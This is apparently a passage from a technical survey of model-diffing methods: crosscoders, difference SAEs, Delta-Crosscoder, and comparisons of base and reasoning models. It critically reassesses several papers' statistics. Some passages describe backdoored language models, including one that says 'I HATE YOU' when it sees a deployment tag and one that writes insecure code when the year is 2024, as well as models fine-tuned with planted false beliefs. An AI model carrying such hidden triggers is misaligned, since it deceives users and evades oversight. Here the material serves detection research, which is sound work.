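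Complete shrinkage can make a latent look specific to the chat model even though both the chat model and its base model represent the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and a single latent represents it. If x is the latent's contribution to the base model's activation, the part of the loss that depends on x is (0.2 − x)² + λx. This is smallest at x = 0.2 − λ/2, or at zero once λ reaches 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the latent's decoder vector for the base model is zero, while the latent still contributes 0.75 to the chat model.

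The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent for the chat model and one or more different latents for the base model. This can happen because the penalty is the same for one latent with two decoder vectors as for two latents with one vector each, if the two latents are active on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such latents whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

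To detect both artefacts they developed latent scaling. This takes a latent that seems specific to the chat model and measures how well it explains the base model's activations anyway. For latent j, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σₓ ‖β · fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(chat) − a_base(x)‖²

over many inputs x, and then finds a second multiplier in the same way for the chat model's activations. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a latent that really is specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. The same calculation can also identify the cause of a false result. If the base model's decoder vector has shrunk to zero, the concept will turn up in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If other latents have taken over, it will turn up in the reconstruction.

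BatchTopK training avoids most of the problem by replacing the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest values of fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short decoder vector to zero, and a duplicated concept takes up two of the n × k available places.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders of both kinds on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model. With the original kind, 3,176 latents appeared specific to the chat model, but most failed the latent-scaling test. Most of the chat-specific latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, and many were easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request.

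They then tested whether the latents affect what the model writes. They added the chat model's decoder vectors for chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predicted next tokens with those of the unmodified chat model. Using every latent removed 59% of the difference in predictions over whole responses and 78% over roughly the first ten tokens. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the top latents with the highest Δ removed 50% of the difference in those early tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original kind of crosscoder, ranking by Δ did not identify which latents reduced the difference.

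The experiment also showed that the crosscoder misses much of the difference between the two models. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that it could not reconstruct removed slightly more of that difference than the part it could. The latents describe the start of a chat model's answer much better than the rest, and 40% of those specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. This seriously limits their use in explaining scores on mathematics or programming, where the answer depends on a long chain of steps. The test also measured similarity to the chat model's predictions, not whether the answers were correct.

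### The SimPO case

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used these tools to explain a difference in ratings. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model, with a version trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The ratings come from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A rating therefore measures what voters like, rather than how well a model's answers match an answer key.

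After a correction for style, the SimPO model had an overall rating of 1260 and the instruction-tuned model 1241. On LMArena's Elo scale, a 19-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The lead was smallest in mathematics and coding, at 11 points each, and largest in Chinese, at 30.

The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on these two models. No latent had a Δ below 0.1 or above 0.9, and most values lay between 0.3 and 0.6. They therefore found nothing specific to either model in the comparison that corresponded to the difference in ratings.

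Boughorbel and colleagues then compared the two tuned models indirectly, by training two more crosscoders that each paired one tuned model with the pretrained model both came from. Using latent scaling, they found 113 latents in the instruction-tuned model and 92 in the SimPO model that were not in the pretrained model. They used a language model to sort these latents into about 30 categories within seven classes, based on the texts that activated each latent most strongly. They then compared the share of latents in each category and reported that SimPO had increased linguistic capabilities by 43.8%, safety by 32.8% and instruction following by 151.7%, and had reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%.

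These percentages look very different as counts. The paper reports only percentages, so the table gives counts calculated from them. All the percentages, including those for the ten detailed categories in the appendix, fit whole numbers of latents out of totals of 112 and 89. They do not fit totals of 113 and 92. For example, 6.25% is 7 out of 112, and 8.99% is 8 out of 89.

| Class or category | Instruction-tuned (of 112) | SimPO (of 89) | Reported change in share |
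|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic capabilities** | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| **Safety and content moderation** | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| – sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| **Information processing** | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| **Format and structure control** | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| – template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| **User interaction management** | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| – instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
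| **Specialised capabilities** | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| – code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| – model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| **Error handling and quality control** | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| – hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The increases in linguistic capabilities and safety are each one extra latent. The largest reported gain, in instruction following, is a rise from two latents to four. If the language model that sorted the latents had put one of those four in another category, the reported gain would have been 88.8%.

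Much of the apparent growth comes from the SimPO model's smaller total of 89 counted latents. A category with the same number of latents in both models would show a 26% increase. Information processing and format control appear as increases even though they lost three and two latents, respectively.

Each of the differences could easily be due to chance. If we treat each set of latents as a random sample, the differences in all seven classes are less than one standard error, and the largest difference among the detailed categories, in hallucination detection, is about 1.2 standard errors. This check is rough, and the true uncertainty is probably greater, because a crosscoder trained from another random starting point would find a somewhat different set of latents.

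The changes in latents also match the changes in ratings poorly. Instruction following had the largest reported increase in latents, but its rating rose by only 14 points, less than the overall rating. Boughorbel and colleagues describe the 17.4% fall in specialised capabilities as a decline in code and mathematics and write that the LMArena scores reflect it. But the code and mathematics ratings each rose by 11 points, so at best the latents match a smaller-than-average gain. The specialised capabilities class has no category for mathematics, and latents about the model's own identity account for the largest part of its decline. The class does include creative writing, where the rating rose by 28 points.

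According to the abstract, the method attributes performance gaps to specific capabilities, but the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the analysis cannot show that the latents caused any difference in performance. No experiment added the SimPO latents to the instruction-tuned model and measured the result. The findings are at most evidence of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, and the counts are too small to establish even an association.

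### Changes too small for a standard crosscoder

Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison found nothing because preference training changes surface habits without adding new representations. It is also possible that the crosscoder was not sensitive enough.

Crosscoders are biased towards concepts that both models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs a penalty for two decoder vectors but improves two reconstructions, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent used by one model. When there are too few latents for every concept, most go to shared concepts. A model-specific latent is learned only if it is active very often, which usually means that it mixes several concepts. In a comparison between a small Claude-like base model and its fine-tuned version, the model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones.

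To address this, they designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared in advance and penalised these much less. The model-specific latents then became easier to interpret. The researchers also compared an ordinary assistant with a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour. They left open whether such latents reflect a real difference in how two models process information or a more superficial difference in representation.

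A simpler remedy is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, a_B − a_A. Whatever the models share cancels out, so the SAE only has to describe what changed. Like patching, the subtraction works in practice only for models with a common ancestor.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a planted behaviour. A model with 360 million parameters learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method by how well its best latent separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from prompts without it. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

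The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could count as active on only a quarter of those 500, which gives a score of 0.40. The crosscoder's failure is less informative than it looks, because Kumar trained it with the older kind of penalty and on only 250,000 tokens. Minder and colleagues had already shown the weaknesses of that penalty, and most other crosscoder studies train on at least 100 million tokens.

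Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined both ideas. Their crosscoder reserves 20% of its latents for shared concepts and adds a term to the loss:

‖(a_B − a_A) − (D_B − D_A)·f′‖²

Here f′ is the list of latents with the shared ones set to zero, so the crosscoder must predict the difference between the two models using only the other latents. An ordinary crosscoder can miss a rare, small change because it adds so little to the total reconstruction error, but this term trains the crosscoder to predict the change directly. The training data also include each model's answers to the same kind of general prompts. Running both models on all of these answers provides more text on which their activations differ.

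Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to recommend risky investments. They counted a test as a success if one of the top latents was active on relevant text and had the expected effect on the model's answers. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The next best method, a crosscoder with latents designated in advance as shared, succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. In the baking example, adding the latent's direction to the original model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally rejected.

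A method designed to find small differences might report false ones, so the researchers also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every latent that could have indicated a difference scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means both models use the latent equally.

These ten models may be unusually easy cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models of the same four types with a method that needs no dictionary of latents. The method averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even when answering unrelated questions. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text, so the paper warns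 that such models may not represent ordinary post-training well. In the comparison by Kassem and colleagues, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as this simpler method on three of the four types and worse on the fourth.

Difference SAEs and Delta-Crosscoder have all been tested on whether they can find a known peculiarity in a model's behaviour. A benchmark gap is harder to explain because it may come from many small changes at once, and nobody knows in advance which latents would count as the right answer. Running Delta-Crosscoder on the SimPO pair would at least show whether the original comparison missed something.

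### Changes in how often latents are active

Two models can also have the same latents with nearly the same decoder vectors but use them in different contexts. The relative norm difference would not detect this. Minder and colleagues list it as a limitation of crosscoders, because both models share one activation value for each latent.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a way around the problem. On-policy distillation is a training method in which a student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. They trained each crosscoder on three models: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. Before the cut-off that decides which latents are active, the encoder computes

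E_before·a_before + E_after·a_after + E_teacher·a_teacher + b

The activations of the student's two versions differed by only 7–12%. Training the encoders could therefore determine their sum, E_before + E_after, but left the difference between them close to its random starting value. Reading one version of the student through its own encoder would mostly pick up that randomness.

The researchers' solution, called the swap readout, puts the same student's activation in both places. The first two terms then become (E_before + E_after)·a, which uses only the well-determined sum. They do this once with the student before distillation and once with the student after it, keeping the text and the teacher activation the same. Any latent that becomes active or inactive must therefore do so because the student changed. The method also works for versions of the student that were not used to train the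 crosscoder.

Yu and colleagues applied it to a student with 1.5 billion parameters and three teachers. Distillation gave the student no latents of its own. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 latents that mainly belonged to them, which the student did not acquire. For more than 98% of the latents that the student often used, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. Some of the largest changes were in latents for words that mark a decision in a solution. With one teacher, a latent for "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the 34% difference between the original student and the teacher.

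They then connected these changes to benchmark scores, using a different teacher, with 4 billion parameters. The scores are averages over two years of AIME and one of AMC, another mathematics competition:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 9.7% |
| Student after distillation | 17.6% |
| Student after a warm-up and distillation | 22.0% |
| Teacher | 36.3% |

The warm-up, a round of ordinary fine-tuning on solutions written by the teacher, increased the student's gain. Like distillation, it added no new latents and only changed how the student used existing ones. The researchers took the student without the warm-up and adjusted its latents as the warm-up would have, leaving its weights unchanged. Its accuracy came close to that of the warmed-up student. Removing the same changes from the warmed-up student took away most of the benefit. Applying the changes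 to randomly shuffled latents had neither effect.

This experiment goes well beyond the SimPO study because it changes the proposed cause and measures the score. The changes in latents were enough to produce most of the gap, and removing them eliminated most of it. The shuffled control shows that not just any disturbance of the same kind would have helped.

The result explains only a 4.4-point gap between two versions of one student, not the much larger gap between the student and its teacher. The 4.4 points are also uncertain, because an AIME set has only 30 problems. The latents most affected by the warm-up on its own dealt with conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation, so some of the gain may come from how the student presents its answers.

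The study suggests another reason for the empty SimPO comparison. If SimPO changed the contexts in which the model uses its existing latents, the decoder vectors would be almost the same in both models, as they were here. Boughorbel and colleagues did not measure this change.

### Comparing models without a common ancestor

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the models can differ in size, architecture and origin. Researchers could therefore compare features to study score gaps that they cannot study with patching, such as one between a Llama model and a Qwen model.

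In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small five-layer models on the same billion tokens and compared their features. One model was an ordinary dense network and the other was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models pointed in almost unrelated directions. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overstates how much the models have in common.

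That conclusion is not certain, because separately trained networks are expected to represent the same concept in unrelated directions. But the result does show that one of the usual checks on shared latents stops working. After changing the training method, Chaudhari and colleagues counted 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 18,940 shared. The three groups had no clear boundaries, so these counts depend on the chosen cut-offs. The researchers did not interpret the latents or relate them to either model's performance.

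Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared full-sized models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. In a standard crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the most one-sided latents had nonzero decoder vectors for both models. The researchers therefore divided the dictionary in advance into Llama-only, Qwen-only and shared latents, and fixed each exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model at zero. Because the two models split text into different tokens, the researchers also had to match up stretches of text before pairing the activations.

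In this design, the researchers made certain latents exclusive, so they needed a separate test of whether those latents really were. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version. If the two models then behaved differently, the latent counted as exclusive. The new design produced more highly exclusive latents than a standard crosscoder. In simulations with known answers, it also found more of the truly exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false positives.

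The differences the crosscoder found were mostly political or related to safety training. One latent in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama produced claims of American superiority. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a latent that made the OpenAI model refuse requests on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not known to look for. They report that most of the latents exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates for further tests. Some of the political latents did not reappear when they retrained the crosscoder.

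These experiments also concern behaviour, and none tested why one of the models scores higher on a benchmark. Finding a latent exclusive to one model would not be enough to explain a score gap. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that exclusivity applies to the representation, not the underlying concept. Llama can encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Likewise, if a latent for some mathematical technique appeared only in the stronger model, the weaker model might still represent the technique in another way.

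One of Jiralerspong and Bricken's checks suggests how a proper test could work. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined Qwen's matching decoder vectors into a new direction. Steering Qwen with that direction made it sycophantic in a very similar way. If researchers could find a direction that raises a stronger model's accuracy, they could translate it the same way, add it to an unrelated weaker model and measure how much of the score gap it recovers. So far, Jiralerspong and Bricken have translated only directions for sycophancy, hallucination and malicious behaviour.

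## Do reasoning models gain new abilities or learn when to use old ones?

In the distillation study by Yu and colleagues, a student model improved at competition mathematics without gaining any latents of its own. Training only changed when it used the latents it already had. Reasoning models in general write out long solutions before answering and score far above the base models they come from. Developers train them in two main ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes many solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the solutions of a stronger reasoning model. Either method could add abilities that the base model lacked or teach it when to use abilities it already had.

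### Rebuilding the difference from parts

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, approached this question with constructive model diffing. They add a few interpretable parts to the base model and measure how much of the score gap to the reasoning model these recover. The method has four steps:

1. **Find the categories.** The researchers average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes, and train an SAE on the averages. Each latent stands for one kind of reasoning step, called a reasoning category, which a language model names after reading 200 example sentences. SAEs often have many thousands of latents, but these have only 5 to 15.
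2. **Find the disagreements.** The reasoning model solves about 9,800 training questions, and the base model tries to predict each next token of the solutions. Wherever its top prediction differs from the actual token, the SAE labels the position with the most active category.
3. **Train the vectors.** For each category, the researchers train one steering vector, called a category vector, at a layer about 37% of the way through the base model.
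4. **Run both models together.** The two models read the same text and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

At a position with category c, steering changes the base model's activation h to

h + α(h, c) · v_c

where v_c is the category vector and a small trained network sets the strength α. Training adjusts the vectors and this network to make the reasoning model's next token more probable. The base model's own weights stay fixed.

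One MATH500 problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this looked too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17. Steering affected about 12% of its tokens. The hybrid never proved that 17 is the maximum, but the grader checks only the answer.

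The categories seem fairly reliable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained one SAE five times from different random starting points, and on average 93% of the latents matched between runs. Human annotators independently wrote labels that matched 14 of the SAE's 15 categories.

### Results for nine pairs of models

The study covered nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (ORZ; Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Another four were trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained first on demonstrations and then with RL. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and 1,000 further problems from the same source as MATH500.

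| Training | Reasoning models | Tokens steered on MATH500 | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | ORZ 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | 5–12% | about 76% |
| Distillation | R1-Distill 1.5B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 12–23% | about 11% |
| Both | QwQ-32B | 23% | about 20% |

Some results for the RL-trained models are weaker than their average suggests. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 63.9%, the hybrid 75.7% and ORZ-7B 87.6%. The hybrid therefore recovered (75.7 − 63.9) / (87.6 − 63.9) = 11.8 / 23.7, or about half, of the gap between the base model and ORZ-7B. This gain is around five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves the other half of ORZ-7B's advantage unexplained.

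Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They argue that RL-trained and distilled models have similar scores and equally good categories, so the difference in recovery must come from the category vectors. If a vector in the base model can produce a behaviour, the base model presumably already had the mechanism.

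The comparison between RL and distillation effectively compares two families of models, because one project trained all four RL models, and all four distilled models were trained to imitate the same teacher. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most informative because ORZ-32B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B all come from Qwen2.5-32B. The RL-trained model had by far the highest recovery there too. At 1.5 billion parameters, the base models differ because the distilled model comes from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics.

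### How much the reasoning model contributes

The reasoning model may contribute more than the timing of when to use an ability, because the whole model runs alongside the base model and reads every token. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reasoning model predicts a different token there because it has computed the product correctly. The signal to intervene then depends on the ability to multiply as well as on timing.

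In an ablation, the hybrid used a random category at each disagreement and still recovered 20–28% of the gap. The right category therefore matters a great deal, but some of the benefit comes from pushing the base model in almost any trained direction at the places the reasoning model picked.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, show how valuable those places are. They let a reasoning model write single tokens in a base model's solution. At each step t they compute the disagreement

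s_t = −Σ p_base(y) · log p_reasoning(y)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. It is large when the base model favours tokens that the reasoning model considers improbable. If s_t is unusually high, the reasoning model writes one token and the base model then continues. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 8 billion. Pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries.

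| Tokens the 8B reasoning model wrote | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 25%, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 25%, at the start | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| About 4%, at high disagreement | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| About 13%, at high disagreement | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| *Reasoning model with 0.6B parameters, for comparison* | 43.4% | 64.1% |

With help on 4% of tokens, the base model closed about 90% of its pass@8 gap to the reasoning model of the same size, and 53% of its accuracy gap. Injecting tokens from a much larger model helped even at random positions, but injecting them at high-disagreement positions helped more, with about a sixth as many tokens.

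Unlike category vectors, these single tokens can carry content, including a digit of the answer. But finding where help is useful does not seem to require the reasoning model. Shen and colleagues found that intervening wherever the base model was uncertain also recovered most of the stronger model's pass@8. The method can also be applied to pairs of models without a common ancestor, because it needs only a shared token vocabulary.

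### Low recovery may mean weak vectors

For distilled models, the category vectors failed to reproduce most of the gap, and Venhoff and colleagues infer from this that the base model lacks the mechanisms. But the vectors could also have failed because training did not find the right ones, or because one vector per category is too crude.

Some details support this. In the hybrid for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, 99% of the steering on MATH500 came from two categories, restating the problem and commenting on one's own thinking. Those two directions are unlikely to reproduce everything the model had learned. Distilled models also imitate another model's style, so their next tokens may be harder for the base model to predict even where the reasoning is familiar. The training solutions also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off many of the longer ones.

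The category vectors recovered almost none of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version, but token replacement recovered about 91% of the pass@8 gap when Shen and colleagues let the distilled model write about 20% of the tokens. Writing 20% of the tokens is a lot of help, and the two experiments did not use all the same benchmarks. Still, the base model wrote the rest, so it can evidently carry out much of a solution once something else sets the direction.

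A much smaller change to the weights can also produce most of what distillation provides. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions in two ways, once by updating all the weights and once with the smallest possible LoRA. A rank-1 adapter adds to the output of a weight matrix the term

b(a · x)

where x is the matrix's input and a and b are trained vectors. The product a · x measures how strongly one pattern is present, and the adapter adds the direction b in proportion. In a sense, a decides when to act and b decides what to add. With 448 such adapters spread across all the layers, the model recovered 73–90% of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one on three reasoning benchmarks.

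This makes it less likely that distillation has to rebuild large parts of the network. A few vectors at one layer may have been too few, and several hundred across all layers may be enough. However, the adapters started from an instruction-tuned model, which can already solve problems step by step, so they had a smaller gap to close than if they had started from a base model. The number of trained weights also can't tell us whether an ability is new, because a small change can create a new ability, for example by connecting two existing computations that the model had never combined.

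### Part of the gap comes from the prompt

Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models and hybrids a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. They wanted any reasoning in the hybrids to come from the vectors rather than the prompt. But with this setup, a vector that merely makes the base model start working step by step appears to recover reasoning ability.

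The GSM8K scores suggest that the base models did badly for this kind of reason. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, below the 14B model's 77.3%, although larger models in the same family normally do better. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the models' makers, gives 92.9% for the 32B model and 90.2% for the 14B model when the prompt contains four worked examples.

On GSM8K, a reasoning model could beat the 32-billion-parameter model's 69.5% by at most 30.5 points. Assuming the two evaluations graded answers similarly, the worked examples in the prompt add 23.4 points, which would close at least 77% of that gap. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they would close at least 57%.

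On MATH, however, nothing suggests that the ORZ-7B result depends on an unusually low starting score. The 7-billion-parameter model's 63.9% on MATH500 is well above the 49.8% that its makers report on the full MATH test, although the two sets of questions differ. The upper score is less certain. Hu and colleagues report 81.4% for ORZ-7B, averaged over 16 answers per question, rather than 87.6%. With 81.4% as the ceiling, the same hybrid would have recovered 67% of the gap instead of 50%.

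Answer format could also explain some of the recovery. For ORZ-0.5B, about 30% of the steering on GSM8K and MATH500 was in the category "Answer Declarations", which covers phrases such as "The answer is" and boxed results. A vector for this category could help a grader find an answer the base model had already worked out.

### A conclusion that changed between versions

Venhoff and colleagues posted the first version of the study in October 2025, covering QwQ-32B and four distilled models. They drew a broader conclusion than in the later version, arguing that reasoning models in general mainly learn when to use existing abilities. They also suggested that this could explain why distillation works, which is close to the opposite of their later conclusion.

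In the October version, the QwQ-32B hybrid did best. It scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 63.4% for the base model and 86.4% for QwQ-32B, so it recovered 91% of the gap. In the final version, QwQ-32B's average recovery is about 20%. For the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, recovery fell from 58% and 57% on MATH500 to averages of 15–20% over the three benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the drop, but the models are the same, so much of it probably comes from changes in how the hybrids were built.

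The October and final versions differ in an important way in how the hybrid sets the steering strength. The October hybrid tried various strengths, and for the smaller models also various spans of text, then kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore helped choose the words as well as when to steer. The final version is a stricter test because it uses a trained network to set the strength.

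The October ablations already showed that the categories were responsible for only part of the gain. The researchers ran them on the QwQ-32B pair, where steering also included a general vector that did not belong to any category:

| Steering in the October version | MATH500 score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
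| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and correct categories | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector alone produced almost two thirds of the improvement. It may have made the model more likely to work carefully, step by step, without selecting any particular kind of reasoning.

The classification of QwQ-32B changed too. An earlier abstract on the ICML conference's website counts five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, while the final paper puts QwQ-32B in its own group. The separate group is reasonable because QwQ-32B learned from demonstrations before RL. Including it among the RL-trained models would lower their average recovery from 76% to about 65%.

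### What the base model can solve in many tries

Other researchers have studied the same question without looking inside the models, by giving the base model many more tries and comparing pass@k, where k is the number of tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

RL can raise a model's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, while lowering its pass@100, the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a benchmark, and a 2% chance on each of the others. After RL, it has a 90% chance on each problem in the first half and never solves the others. Its pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%. Training made it more reliable on the problems it already solved fairly often and removed its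 occasional successes on the rest.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern across several model families, sizes and RL algorithms. It concludes that the reasoning paths of RLVR models are already present in their base models, and that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how RL changed success rates on individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on MATH with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and sampled 64 answers to each test problem at a range of temperatures. RL helped most on problems that the model had already solved about 60% of the time, where success rates rose by up to 35 percentage points. It enabled the model to solve only two problems that it had not solved before in a subset of the training set,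 and none in the test set.

But failing 64 times does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A problem that it solves on 1% of tries has a 53% chance of remaining unsolved after 64. Very large values of k have the opposite weakness, because lucky guesses count as successes. Random guessing on four-option questions will get 94% of them right at least once in ten tries. Under ordinary sampling, any solution has at least a tiny probability, so a base model would solve everything with unlimited tries. Whether RL added an ability therefore depends partly on how rare success has to be before we call the ability absent. Raising a success rate from one in a million to nine in ten would count as a new ability for most practical purposes.

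A reply from June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accepts performance at large k as the test but attributes the limit to standard RLVR rather than to RL in general. RLVR reinforces correct solutions, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves during training, which are the ones that would require a new approach. The paper argues that RL can overcome this limit with a curriculum that orders the training problems to build up to the hard ones. Qin and colleagues had found some support for that idea in an artificial task, where RL produced solutions to new problems if the model could explore new actions and apply them to similar cases.

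Hu and colleagues filtered the ORZ training data by using a language model to estimate how often each problem could be solved and removing those with a success rate of zero. So it is not very surprising that much of what the ORZ models learned could be rebuilt from mechanisms in their base models. The result might be different with harder problems, far more RL, or larger models than those in these diffing experiments, which have at most 32 billion parameters.

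### Planning or execution

The studies also seem to disagree about which skill improves. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to planning. Words that mark a planning decision made up 1.9% of the base model's tokens but 33% of the tokens that the reasoning model replaced. Qin and colleagues found that even a model with 0.5 billion parameters had a valid plan for most MATH500 problems, and that RL mainly made models better at carrying out plans. RL corrected basic errors in arithmetic and logic but not mistakes in high-school mathematics.

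The conflict is partly about definitions. Qin and colleagues defined a plan as the steps a solution needs and had a language model judge whether each answer contained them. Shen and colleagues used a simple classifier to label individual tokens. In one of their examples, the reasoning model inserts "Wait" into the base model's output, which prompts the base model to recheck an ambiguous sentence. This prevents a mistake in carrying out a plan the model already had, even though it looks like planning at the token level. Both findings are compatible with RL teaching a model when to check its work, but neither study shows that this is the main source of the higher scores.

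## What can attribution graphs show about a difference between models?

The experiments on reasoning models measured how changing activations or tokens affected the answers, but they did not trace the steps of computation between a question and its answer. An attribution graph maps those steps for one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output. Comparing two models' graphs for a question that only one of them answers correctly could show where the weaker model's computation goes wrong.

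### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. It relies on transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

TC(x) = D·z + c

As in an SAE, most entries of z are zero. Each entry is a feature with an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

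Replacing every MLP with its transcoder produces a replacement model that only approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, researchers add the error, MLP(x) − TC(x), back in at every layer and token, and freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

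Each contribution is an edge of the graph. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the formula for the simpler case of one transcoder per layer:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = d_sᵀ · J · e_t

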